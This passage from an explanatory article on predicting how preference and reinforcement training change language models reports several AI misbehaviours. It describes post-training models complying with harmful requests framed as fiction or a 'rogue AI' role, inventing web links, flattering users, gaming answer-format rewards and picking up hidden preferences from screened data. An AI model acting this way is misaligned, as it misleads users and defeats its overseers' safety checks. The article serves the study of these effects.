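The first DPO update is consistent with this. At that point the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms in the DPO formula are zero. The gradient therefore weights every pair equally, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Later, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates correctly. Once the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches 2, a pair counts about a quarter as much as at the start.

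The main difference from GRPO is that preference pairs often come from other models, whereas in GRPO the policy writes all the answers itself. Suppose the café adviser praises one plan in ten, and a developer trains it on pairs from a more effusive model. Each chosen response contains one compliment and each rejected response contains five. The difference within each pair predicts less praise. But the chosen responses contain more praise than the adviser's usual answers, so moving towards them could make it give more praise.

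### What the labels favour

Researchers can find out what a preference dataset rewards without using the model that will train on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven public datasets. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the features that differ between the two responses, from expressed preferences, the features that predict the rater's choice. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether raters prefer formality, just as GRPO can't reinforce a feature that all the answers in a group share.

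Their method converts both responses in a pair to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs. The researchers keep a description only if a second language model, using the description alone, gives other pairs labels that correlate with the feature. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the length difference fixed.

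| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The LMArena dataset consists of votes from visitors to a website who choose between two models' answers, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public preference dataset. The two datasets favour opposite behaviours on dangerous requests, so the effect of mixing them depends on the proportions.

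These few features predict the labels fairly well. They scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The features also matched 60% of the explanations that raters wrote for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

A forecast would again use plain correlations, without the control for length. More importantly, these tests measure how well the features predict labels, which is a weaker achievement than predicting what a model will learn from them. In one result that goes further, safety improved by 37% on RewardBench 2 after the researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples that the refusal feature had identified. But that benchmark tests reward models, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the data would behave.

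### From pairs to concepts

The most direct test of such forecasts comes from Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools. In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues published predictions for Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and compared them with the results of DPO. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on Ai2's example answers before applying DPO.

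They ran every prompt and response through this starting model and recorded the activity of about 65,000 SAE features. They grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters, then analysed the pairs in two ways.

The feature-first view starts from a cluster of response features and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour it. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. For pair $i$ and feature cluster $m$, the score $u_{i,m}$ is the share of the cluster's features present only in the chosen response minus the share present only in the rejected one. If 8 of a cluster's 20 features are present only in the chosen response and 3 only in the rejected one, the score is (8 − 3)/20 = 0.25.

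The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics and compared each topic with the rest of the data:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside topic } k \;-\; \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside it}.$$

The topics group pairs by the features active in either response, regardless of which one the rater chose. Two pairs about violence therefore belong together even if the rater chose a refusal in one pair and rejected a refusal in the other. Topics formed from the chosen-minus-rejected scores would each have shown a strong preference by construction.

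Subtracting the scores for the rest of the dataset from a topic's scores removes preferences that run through the whole dataset, such as one for longer responses, and leaves those specific to the topic. DPO would still teach the general preferences, so a forecast of overall behaviour also needs the scores before subtraction.

The prompt-first view takes one kind of prompt at a time and compares the chosen responses with the rejected ones. The researchers clustered features that are active on the same prompts, and separately clustered response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt cluster, they compared the response differences for the prompts that expressed it most strongly with those in the remaining data. This separates, for example, refusals of dangerous prompts from refusals of harmless requests for advice.

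### The test on Llama and Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after they trained it with DPO, and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The predicted and actual changes had an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the feature-first view and 0.58 for the prompt-first view. If these values come from straight-line fits, they correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76.

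The researchers had expected the prompt-first view to do worse because many of its prompt clusters each contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. A within-pair correlation measured on 260 pairs has a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.002 for the whole dataset. So few pairs may also have little influence on a model that trains on 260,000.

The feature-first view had a good result even though none of the pairs came from the model being trained. Ai2 had assembled Dolci for its own Olmo models, partly by pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's. In this case at least, differences between other models' answers predicted well how the policy's own answers would change.

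The pipeline also produced specific warnings, the most serious of which concerned compliance with harmful requests. Dolci contains pairs in which the prompt presents such a request as fiction, the chosen response complies, and the rejected response refuses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announced the work, quotes a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer. After DPO, the model tended to accept such framings. For example, it answered a request about an illegally modified handgun, presented as research for a thriller, that it had refused before training.

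This warning also proved correct on prompts from outside Dolci. On standard tests of harmful requests, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all refused less often after DPO. The largest was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. All four also refused fewer harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous. Training on these datasets seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, which is an improvement for harmless requests but a fault for harmful ones.

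The prompt-first view led to narrower findings:

- On sensitive topics, such as recovery from problems at work, the trained model added many more web links. When the researchers checked them by hand, almost all were invented.
- In response to profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics, the model praised the user, whereas the earlier version had answered neutrally. General tests of sycophancy showed hardly any change, partly because the model already scored high before DPO.
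- The model became more willing to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. In the Dolci pairs, the chosen response writes the scene and the rejected one politely declines.
- The model got better at naming the benchmark from which a question came, which could make its scores on those benchmarks less trustworthy.

Ai2 (2026) distinguishes between the first warning and the fan fiction. Researchers already test for compliance with harmful requests, and the pipeline helped trace this known problem to individual preference pairs. Nobody would have written a test for the fan fiction, and a forecast with a fixed list of features could not have found it.

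The forecast that fan fiction would increase was right, but the matching preference pairs were apparently not the only cause. When the researchers removed those pairs from Dolci, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write these stories. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, and they suspect that other preference pairs amplified a tendency the model already had.

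### How much does an R² of 0.9 show?

A high $R^2$ can come from a few large changes. Suppose that 10 of 100 feature clusters move by 10 units, half of them up and half down, and a forecast gets all 10 exactly right. The other 90 move by about one unit in random directions, and the forecast predicts no change for them. The $R^2$ is then 1 − 90/1,090, or 0.92, even though the forecast contains no information about those 90 clusters. Formatting and the tone of a typical assistant were prominent in the feature-first results, and these are among the easiest changes to notice without a forecast. The paper gives no $R^2$ for a simpler method, such as counting words and headers or asking a language model to read the pairs. Goodfire claims an advantage over the language model because its method measures concepts that the starting model already represents, but establishing that advantage would require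 a comparison on the same data.

Both figures were measured on responses to prompts from Dolci, the dataset the model had just trained on. A model can change more on familiar prompts than on the new ones users ask. The results on harmful requests show that one change carried over to new prompts, but not that the $R^2$ would be as high there. The forecast and the outcome also relied on the same SAE features, so a mislabelled cluster can still move exactly as predicted, and the $R^2$ does not validate the labels. It is also unclear which autoencoder produced the result. The main text describes one at layer 24 of the model, while the appendix describes one at layer 20, and their training texts partly differ.

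We also can't tell how many false alarms there were. The 814 feature clusters and 512 topics give more than 400,000 possible combinations. By default, the public viewer shows only those that keep the same sign in both halves of the data, but a pure noise effect will do so half the time. Bhalla and colleagues rank the combinations by the smaller of their two half-sample effects, which is more selective. However, they split the data into odd and even rows, so pairs built from the same template can fall in both halves. In the instructions, Goodfire warns that the viewer's test statistics are inflated and recommends them only for ranking. Bhalla and colleagues describe predictions from the prompt-first view that came true but do not report what share of the top-ranked ones did.

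The announcement says the method predicts which behaviours "RL will amplify or suppress", but every training run in the study used DPO. Goodfire lists reinforcement learning with verifiers and online training among its plans. The difference matters because all of DPO's pairs are available from the start, while in online training the policy keeps writing new answers, so the features that correlate with reward can change during the run.

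Goodfire and Ai2 both stand to gain from a favourable account. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial platform, Silico, and the announcement invites readers to sign up. In its article, Ai2 uses the work to argue for open datasets like its own. But Dolci and the viewer are public, so outsiders can inspect the predictions and repeat the training. Some independent evidence already supports the most important finding, the loss of safeguards.

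### Predicting changes in a model's values

In July 2026, another group of researchers tried to predict how training changes the values a model expresses. They used about 44,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property and orientation towards goals. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the judgements into a ranking. For Ai2's Olmo-3-7B, values related to safety rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and fell again during DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiers, changed the ranking least.

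To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example as a vector and compared three ways of computing it. The first used the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's internal activity. The second used the difference in internal activity between the chosen and rejected responses or, for supervised fine-tuning, between the example answer and the model's own. The third used text embeddings from a separate model instead of internal activity. The researchers also computed a vector for each value from answers that strongly expressed it. They then predicted the change in each value from how far the average training example pointed in that value's direction.

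Across several models and datasets, the predicted and actual changes usually had a positive rank correlation, but its size varied widely and the researchers considered the result inconclusive. Internal activity worked best for DPO, and text embeddings worked best for supervised fine-tuning. Training on a dataset of faulty code reduced some safety-related values that the text never mentioned. Embeddings failed on this dataset, while internal activity gave a moderate correlation. One per cent of the examples produced similar predictions, which suggests that the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

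Much of this success may come from a single factor, because many of the 265 values go together with refusing and fall together when a model starts to refuse less. A forecast that got only the direction of refusals right would therefore seem to predict dozens of values. The researchers also wrote questions that rarely provoke refusals, but the values still moved partly together, as though the model had become more or less cautious in general. The Goodfire figure may have a similar weakness, since 814 feature clusters need not represent 814 independent changes.

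Their method also predicts only how the changes rank relative to one another. A dataset may score positively for almost every value, because the directions share a component unrelated to any particular value. A positive score for honesty is therefore no evidence by itself that honesty will increase. The sign of a within-group covariance, by contrast, predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease.

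The clearest failure was on HH-Harmless, the part of Anthropic's preference data that deals with harmful requests. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer, but Olmo became less safe after DPO. The pairs came from older, cruder models, and even the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

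The model's starting point also mattered in another experiment, where it was easier to strengthen a tendency that earlier training had instilled than to reverse it. The researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 pairs from its own DPO data, then repeated the run with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The swapped labels made the model distinctly more cautious, while the original labels produced a smaller and less predictable change. If only the differences within pairs mattered, the two runs should have produced opposite changes of similar size.

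A sensible precaution is to sample the model's own answers to the same prompts and measure the feature in them as well as in the chosen and rejected responses. If the model's value lies between the other two, the difference within the pair is probably a fair guide. If both responses' values lie on the same side of the model's, as in HH-Harmless, the forecast deserves little trust. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own answers as the baseline for supervised fine-tuning. It derives a direction in the model's internal activity for a trait such as sycophancy, then measures how much further the training answers lie in that direction than the model's own answers. Datasets with a larger gap generally produced more of the trait after training. However, predicting how much more requires having already trained the same model on other datasets, and someone has to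 choose the trait beforehand.

### When nothing in the text gives the behaviour away

Comparing chosen and rejected responses can reveal a behaviour only if it leaves some trace in the features one measures. This condition can fail in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as a preference for pandas from fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects, but they used supervised fine-tuning, so there were no rejected responses to compare.

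Their method imitates the effect of training by altering the model's internal activity. They run every training example through the untrained model, record the activity at the last token of each, and average the results at every layer to get $h$, a summary of the dataset. They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding $\alpha h$ to its activity, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the altered model names pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, they predict that fine-tuning will have the same effect.

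They tested this on datasets that people and language models had screened to remove any visible connection to the target. A keyword search and a language model reading the data both found nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
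| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the direction was right, but the predicted increase was about a seventh of the actual one. The prediction for New York City was entirely wrong. The model's preference for the city fell, but fine-tuning on ordinary, unbiased data also reduced it, to 0.8%, so the fall was probably a side effect of fine-tuning itself, which a summary of the data cannot capture.

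The researchers also predicted how often the model would comply with unsafe requests after training. They correctly predicted that the rate, 40.8% before training, would rise on all four datasets they tested, but not which datasets would raise it most. The two datasets of ordinary instructions had the highest predicted rates, 47.3% and 52.1%, but the lowest actual ones, 41.9% and 44.9%. For secure and insecure computer code, the predictions were about 45% and the actual rates were 47.9% and 45.4%, so a developer who used the predictions to choose the safest dataset would have picked one of the two that raised compliance most.

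The choice of $\alpha$ is another difficulty. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the "best result" as the prediction, without saying how they decided which was best. If they compared the results with the known outcome, the procedure was not a forecast. If they took the highest rate, the procedure could never have predicted a decrease, because $\alpha = 0$ gives the untrained model's rate. Adding and subtracting the vector can also have similar effects. For the instruction data that mentioned safety, adding $2h$ raised the unsafe rate to 47.3%, and subtracting $2h$ raised it to 48.0%. At $\alpha = 3$ the model mostly produced nonsense. Adding a random vector lowered the unsafe rate, so the dataset's summary contains some relevant information, but these results make it hard to tell whether training will raise or lower the rate.

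With this method, a prediction for Qwen3-14B took about seven and a half minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for fine-tuning. As few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise, but every example in that dataset carried the bias, and a realistic mixture would be harder. The time saved is modest for a model of this size, since a developer could train it and ask the same questions afterwards. Both approaches require someone to think of the right questions. The method reveals a preference for pandas only if the test includes questions about animals, so it can check for a suspected preference but, unlike the search that found the fan fiction, can't identify one that nobody suspected.

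## Why can the same reward teach different models different things?

Training can only select among the answers a model gives. Suppose a reward model gives every answer about the night café 0.1 points, then adds 0.6 if the answer warns about the lack of trade and 0.8 if it praises the plan. A developer uses it to train three models that each give the warning in half of their answers. The first model praises the plan half the time, whether or not it warns. The second never praises the plan. The third either warns or praises in every answer, but never does both.

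| Model | Covariance of warnings with reward | Covariance of praise with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Praises independently of warning | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Never praises | +0.15 | 0 |
| Either warns or praises | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The second model will not learn to praise, even though praise would earn more than a warning, because none of its samples contain praise for training to strengthen. The third model earns 0.6 points for each warning but will warn less often, because each warning takes the place of praise worth 0.8.

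GRPO also changes how fast this happens, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviations for the three models are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the covariances for warnings become +0.3, +0.5 and −0.5. The third model therefore loses warnings as quickly as the second gains them, although the rewards for its two kinds of answer differ by only 0.2 points.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar contrast in models trained on mathematics problems. In a base model, not yet tuned to follow instructions, the features that training suppressed most were active on garbled characters, stray code and runs of blank lines. In an instruction-tuned model, the most suppressed features were active on wordy connecting phrases and heavy formatting. The tuned model presumably produced little garbled text for training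 to discourage.

A forecast therefore applies to one combination of reward, starting policy, prompts and algorithm.

### Reward errors that do no harm

The starting policy also affects whether a mistake in the reward matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a faulty reward with training on the true one. Its theory covers ordinary gradient steps on a softmax policy with a single prompt. In the simplest case, each answer has its own parameter, which rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. An error therefore has little effect if the answer is improbable or if its reward is below average anyway.

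| Error in the reward | Condition | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the policy's average | The answer is not the best one | Usually harmless |
| Wrong score for an improbable answer | Training is short enough | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | It is more probable than the best answer | Can be helpful |
| Middling score for a bad answer | It is more probable than the best answer | Can slow learning |
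| Higher score for a bad answer than for the best | | Can cause reward hacking |

The third row is surprising. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rates are 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains much faster, and once it makes up nearly every sample, the average reward is close to 0.8 and training almost stops. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, so it gains from the start.

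Shang and colleagues saw both outcomes in simulations with these three rewards, and the delay was longer when the best answer started out rarer. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Their bounds on the ratio are weaker, implying only that the time with the correct reward, divided by the time with the faulty one, grows with the thirteenth root of the best answer's rarity. The trap also depends on the algorithm. Under an exponential tilt, the best answer gains on the mediocre one from the start because its reward is higher.

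The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 points for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 point only for following both. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers follow an easy instruction and, independently, 5% follow a hard one. With partial credit, following the easy instruction has a covariance of 0.12 with reward, and following the hard one has a covariance of 0.024. With the all-or-nothing reward, the covariances are 0.012 and 0.029, so the hard instruction has the larger one.

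The experiments mostly fit this calculation. When one instruction was noticeably easier for the starting model, partial credit could teach it only that instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit quickly taught two instructions of unequal difficulty and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

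### Thirteen reward models and four policies

If the effect of an error depends on the policy, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test should be a poor guide to what training on it will achieve. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy for each policy.

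They tested this with four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They used RLOO to train each model on 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Policy-dependent accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but none of the accuracy measures had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to test answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

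With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for any one language model is compatible with no relationship. The improvement is more credible because it also appeared with other prompts, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. Accuracy on the training prompts also predicted the gains much better than did accuracy on RewardBench 2, the general test of reward models.

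A within-group forecast scores the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so errors on answers the policy never writes do not affect it. The comparison did not include such a forecast, so it's unknown whether one would have predicted the gains better.

### How much each group counts

The algorithm determines how much influence each prompt has. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's weights depend strongly on the number of successes in a group. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1.

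The next table also gives each group's total weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of its advantages. It compares GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and with SignBalance, the paper's proposed replacement. SignBalance gives every success an advantage of 1 and divides a penalty equal to the successes' total among the failures.

| Successes out of 16 | Each success (GRPO) | Each failure (GRPO) | Group total (GRPO) | Group total (no division) | Group total (SignBalance) |
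|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 13.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 30 |

Under GRPO, a lone success gets a large weight, but its group as a whole has about half the influence of an evenly split group. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the group with the lone success would have about a quarter of the influence. The division therefore roughly doubles the relative influence of very hard and very easy prompts.

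GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can change the direction of a forecast. Suppose a training set has four hard prompts for every evenly split one. On each hard prompt, one attempt in 16 succeeds, and trying a second method is 30 percentage points more common among successes than among failures. On the evenly split prompts, half the attempts succeed, and trying a second method is 40 points less common among successes. By the earlier formula for pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's total push is 4 × 3.87 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.4 = +1.4, so the model tries a second method more often. Without the division, the push is 4 × 0.94 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.5, so it does so less often.

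The ranking should therefore use the advantages that the training code will compute. For GRPO, the formula for $\rho_f$ already does this if it sums over all rollouts at once. Averaging separate correlations for each prompt would give every prompt the same weight.

Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a failed rollout of 2,000 tokens is penalised half as strongly per token as one of 1,000. Dividing each advantage by the rollout's length before computing the correlation reproduces this effect.

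### Lucky guesses

The large weight on lone successes is a concern when a model can succeed by luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer as

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the chance of reaching it by reasoning and $p_g$ the chance of reaching it some other way, such as guessing. With four options, $p_g$ is 25%. If the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time, it's right 32.5% of the time, and more than two-thirds of its successes are guesses.

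The paper argues that GRPO therefore teaches models to guess. The covariance rule doesn't support this in general. In the example, guesses make up 69% of the successes but all of the failures, so GRPO discourages guessing on average. Luck mainly adds noise, because whatever else a lucky answer contains is also strongly reinforced. Over thousands of prompts most of this noise cancels out, but in a small sample a few lucky answers can determine a feature's rank. One can check for this by recomputing the ranking without the groups that had a single success.

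The experiments are inconclusive. With SignBalance, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics tests, against 34.2% with GRPO. It gained most on tests with few possible answers but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers. The largest gain, 6.3 points on SAT questions, probably represents about four more correct answers, because all the reported SAT scores are multiples of 1/64. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average on the same eight tests. SignBalance also weights groups unequally. A lone failure among 15 successes has an advantage of −15, so the gains could come from the extra weight on easy prompts instead of the reduced weight on lucky guesses.

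Guessing probably matters less in open-ended mathematics than the paper suggests. Picking at random from the ten most common answers in the MATH training set would be right for about 2% of problems, not the 20.6% the paper calculates, which is the share of problems whose answer is among the ten. Always answering "2" would be right for 2.7%.

### When a model's own votes set the reward

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on questions without supplied answers. It answers each question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Two models can therefore get different rewards under the same rule. If one most often answers 7 and the other 9, training reinforces 7 in the first and 9 in the second.

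In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question to see when a vote among them is reliable. Answers that came up very often were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between were unpredictable. GRPO gives responses that match the winning answer a larger advantage when fewer of them match. With 32 responses, each matching response has an advantage of 2.65 if 4 match and 0.38 if 28 do.

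When the researchers replaced these advantages with a fixed +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to between one and two problems. The fixed advantages also no longer sum to zero, so when few responses agree, the penalties far outweigh the rewards. This imbalance may explain part of the improvement.

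The full method also discards responses of middling frequency as unreliable and finally fine-tunes the model on its own majority answers. The most helpful step differed between models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final fine-tuning contributed 5.9 of the 7.0 points gained on average across three tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it contributed only 0.1 of 4.5 points, while discarding the unreliable responses contributed 3.4.

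A forecast for this kind of training has to use votes from the policy that will be trained, and the winning answers can change as that policy changes. The sample should also include some questions with known answers. Otherwise, one cannot tell whether a feature correlates with correct answers or only with popular ones.

### Which internal features rose during training

The main experiment by Du and colleagues shows what a forecast for a mathematics run would have to predict. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. They trained one SAE on internal activity from all 13, so that each of its 12,288 features meant the same thing at every checkpoint.

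Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that rose were active on arithmetic operators, mathematical markup, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while those that fell were active on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 steps.

The reward explains much of this, because it was 1 only if the answer was correct and in a box or between answer tags. The share of responses with such a wrapper rose from 9% to 53%, and the share that earned the reward rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share with a correct answer, wrapped or not, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activity, without any training, led it to use a wrapper in 60% of its responses, and 19.2% of its responses would have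 earned the reward.

A forecast based on the starting rates alone could have anticipated the emphasis on wrappers, because those rates imply a correlation with reward of about 0.72 for using the wrapper and about 0.37 for getting the right answer. These correlations pool all the questions, and much of the variation in correctness is between easy and hard questions, which training cannot change, so the within-group correlation for correctness is probably lower still. Correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, so the early changes were a poor guide to the effect of longer training.

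The study is not a forecast, because its autoencoder needed activity from the later checkpoints. The study also correlated features with reward across checkpoints, which has the same weakness as correlating across a whole run of Diplomacy games. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93, but responses with more paragraph breaks need not have scored higher than other responses to the same question. The researchers measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. All the responses in a group share that token, so a feature measured there has no within-group correlation with reward. Testing a forecast would require measuring the features in the responses themselves.

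What a reward teaches also depends on the training algorithm and the prompts. Across four training methods, the changes in all features had an average rank correlation of 0.42, though some of the disagreement may be chance variation between runs. The feature for arithmetic operators rose by 0.47 with GRPO on hard problems and by 0.81 on a mixture that included easier ones. In another, much longer run, responses to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model gave only the tagged answer, while the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems outside the training set.

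## Can behaviours that are rare or absent at the start be predicted?

If a policy shows a behaviour in one answer out of a thousand, about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will contain an example. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing one, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. A sample of 4,000 answers, eight for each of 500 prompts, would contain about four examples. Even if answers with the behaviour earn two standard deviations more reward than the others, the correlation between the behaviour and reward is only 0.06, below the threshold of about 0.08 for a list of 10,000 features.

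Such a behaviour can still take over during training. Under the exponential tilt, its odds grow exponentially:

$$\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{a}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting frequency and $a$ is the accumulated reward advantage, which is the behaviour's extra reward multiplied by the strength of the tilt so far. The table compares this growth with the first-order forecast, $p_0 + p_0(1-p_0)\,a$.

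| Accumulated advantage | Frequency under the tilt | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 89% | 1.0% |

The first-order forecast has the right sign but does not predict the takeover. Because growth is exponential, a rough estimate of the starting frequency is often good enough. A behaviour that is ten times rarer needs only 2.3 more units of advantage to reach the same level.

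Real training can be much slower at the start than the tilt suggests. Ordinary gradient steps on a softmax policy scale with each answer's probability, so they barely change the probability of a rare answer. With two possible answers whose rewards differ by 1, these steps take about 500 units of training to raise the better answer from 0.1% to 50%, whereas the tilt takes 7. Both figures ignore sampling, and a real run can't reward the behaviour until it appears in a sampled group.

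### Counting the groups that could teach a behaviour

One can estimate before training how often that will happen. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* does so with the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins:

$$D = \sum_i k_i\left(1-(1-q_i)^{G}\right),$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem $i$ uses the action and succeeds, $G$ is the group size and $k_i$ is the number of times the problem appears. The experiments used small models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. Across 400 runs, about one run in ten learned to switch tools when $D$ was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

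The average frequency of a behaviour is not enough to calculate $D$. Suppose a behaviour succeeds in 2% of attempts on one prompt in twenty and never occurs elsewhere, for an average of 0.1%. If each prompt appears once, a run of 102,400 attempts would produce, on average, about 99 groups with at least one success if the groups have 4 attempts, but only about 20 if they have 256. In the puzzle experiments, with the same number of attempts, the model learned the switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 and in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

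Below the threshold, training made the rare action rarer because it kept rewarding the familiar one. None of 90 runs learned the switch when the original training data had shown it in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, and the rare action lost between a quarter and a half of its already small probability. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned the switch, compared with 15.1 predicted from the count.

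A behaviour can even emerge on prompts where the model never tries it. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, apparently because it had learned a general habit from the others. The absence of a behaviour on one type of prompt is therefore weak evidence that it won't emerge there if it succeeds on other types.

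The figure of 35 groups applies only to these puzzles and this training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised the number of groups needed two- to threefold, and a strong drift penalty or division by the standard deviation raised it by about half. The models had at most 85 million parameters. The researchers could not test the figure on OLMo-3-7B because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

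Partial credit further complicates the count because it can lead a policy towards a behaviour it almost never completes. In a film-quote task from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B produced the target about 0.5% of the time before training. Training failed with a sparse reward but raised the rate to nearly 50% with a denser one. Counting complete successes before training would have given the same result for both rewards, so when a reward gives partial credit, one should also look for the intermediate steps.

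A behaviour that is rare before training may consist of steps that are each fairly likely. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in a text where a model's predictions differed clearly before and after training. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% before training. With another recipe, SimpleRL, almost none did. This suggests that training mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible. A sequence of such tokens can still be very rare. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 20%, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in ten million.

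### Starting frequency and the speed of a takeover

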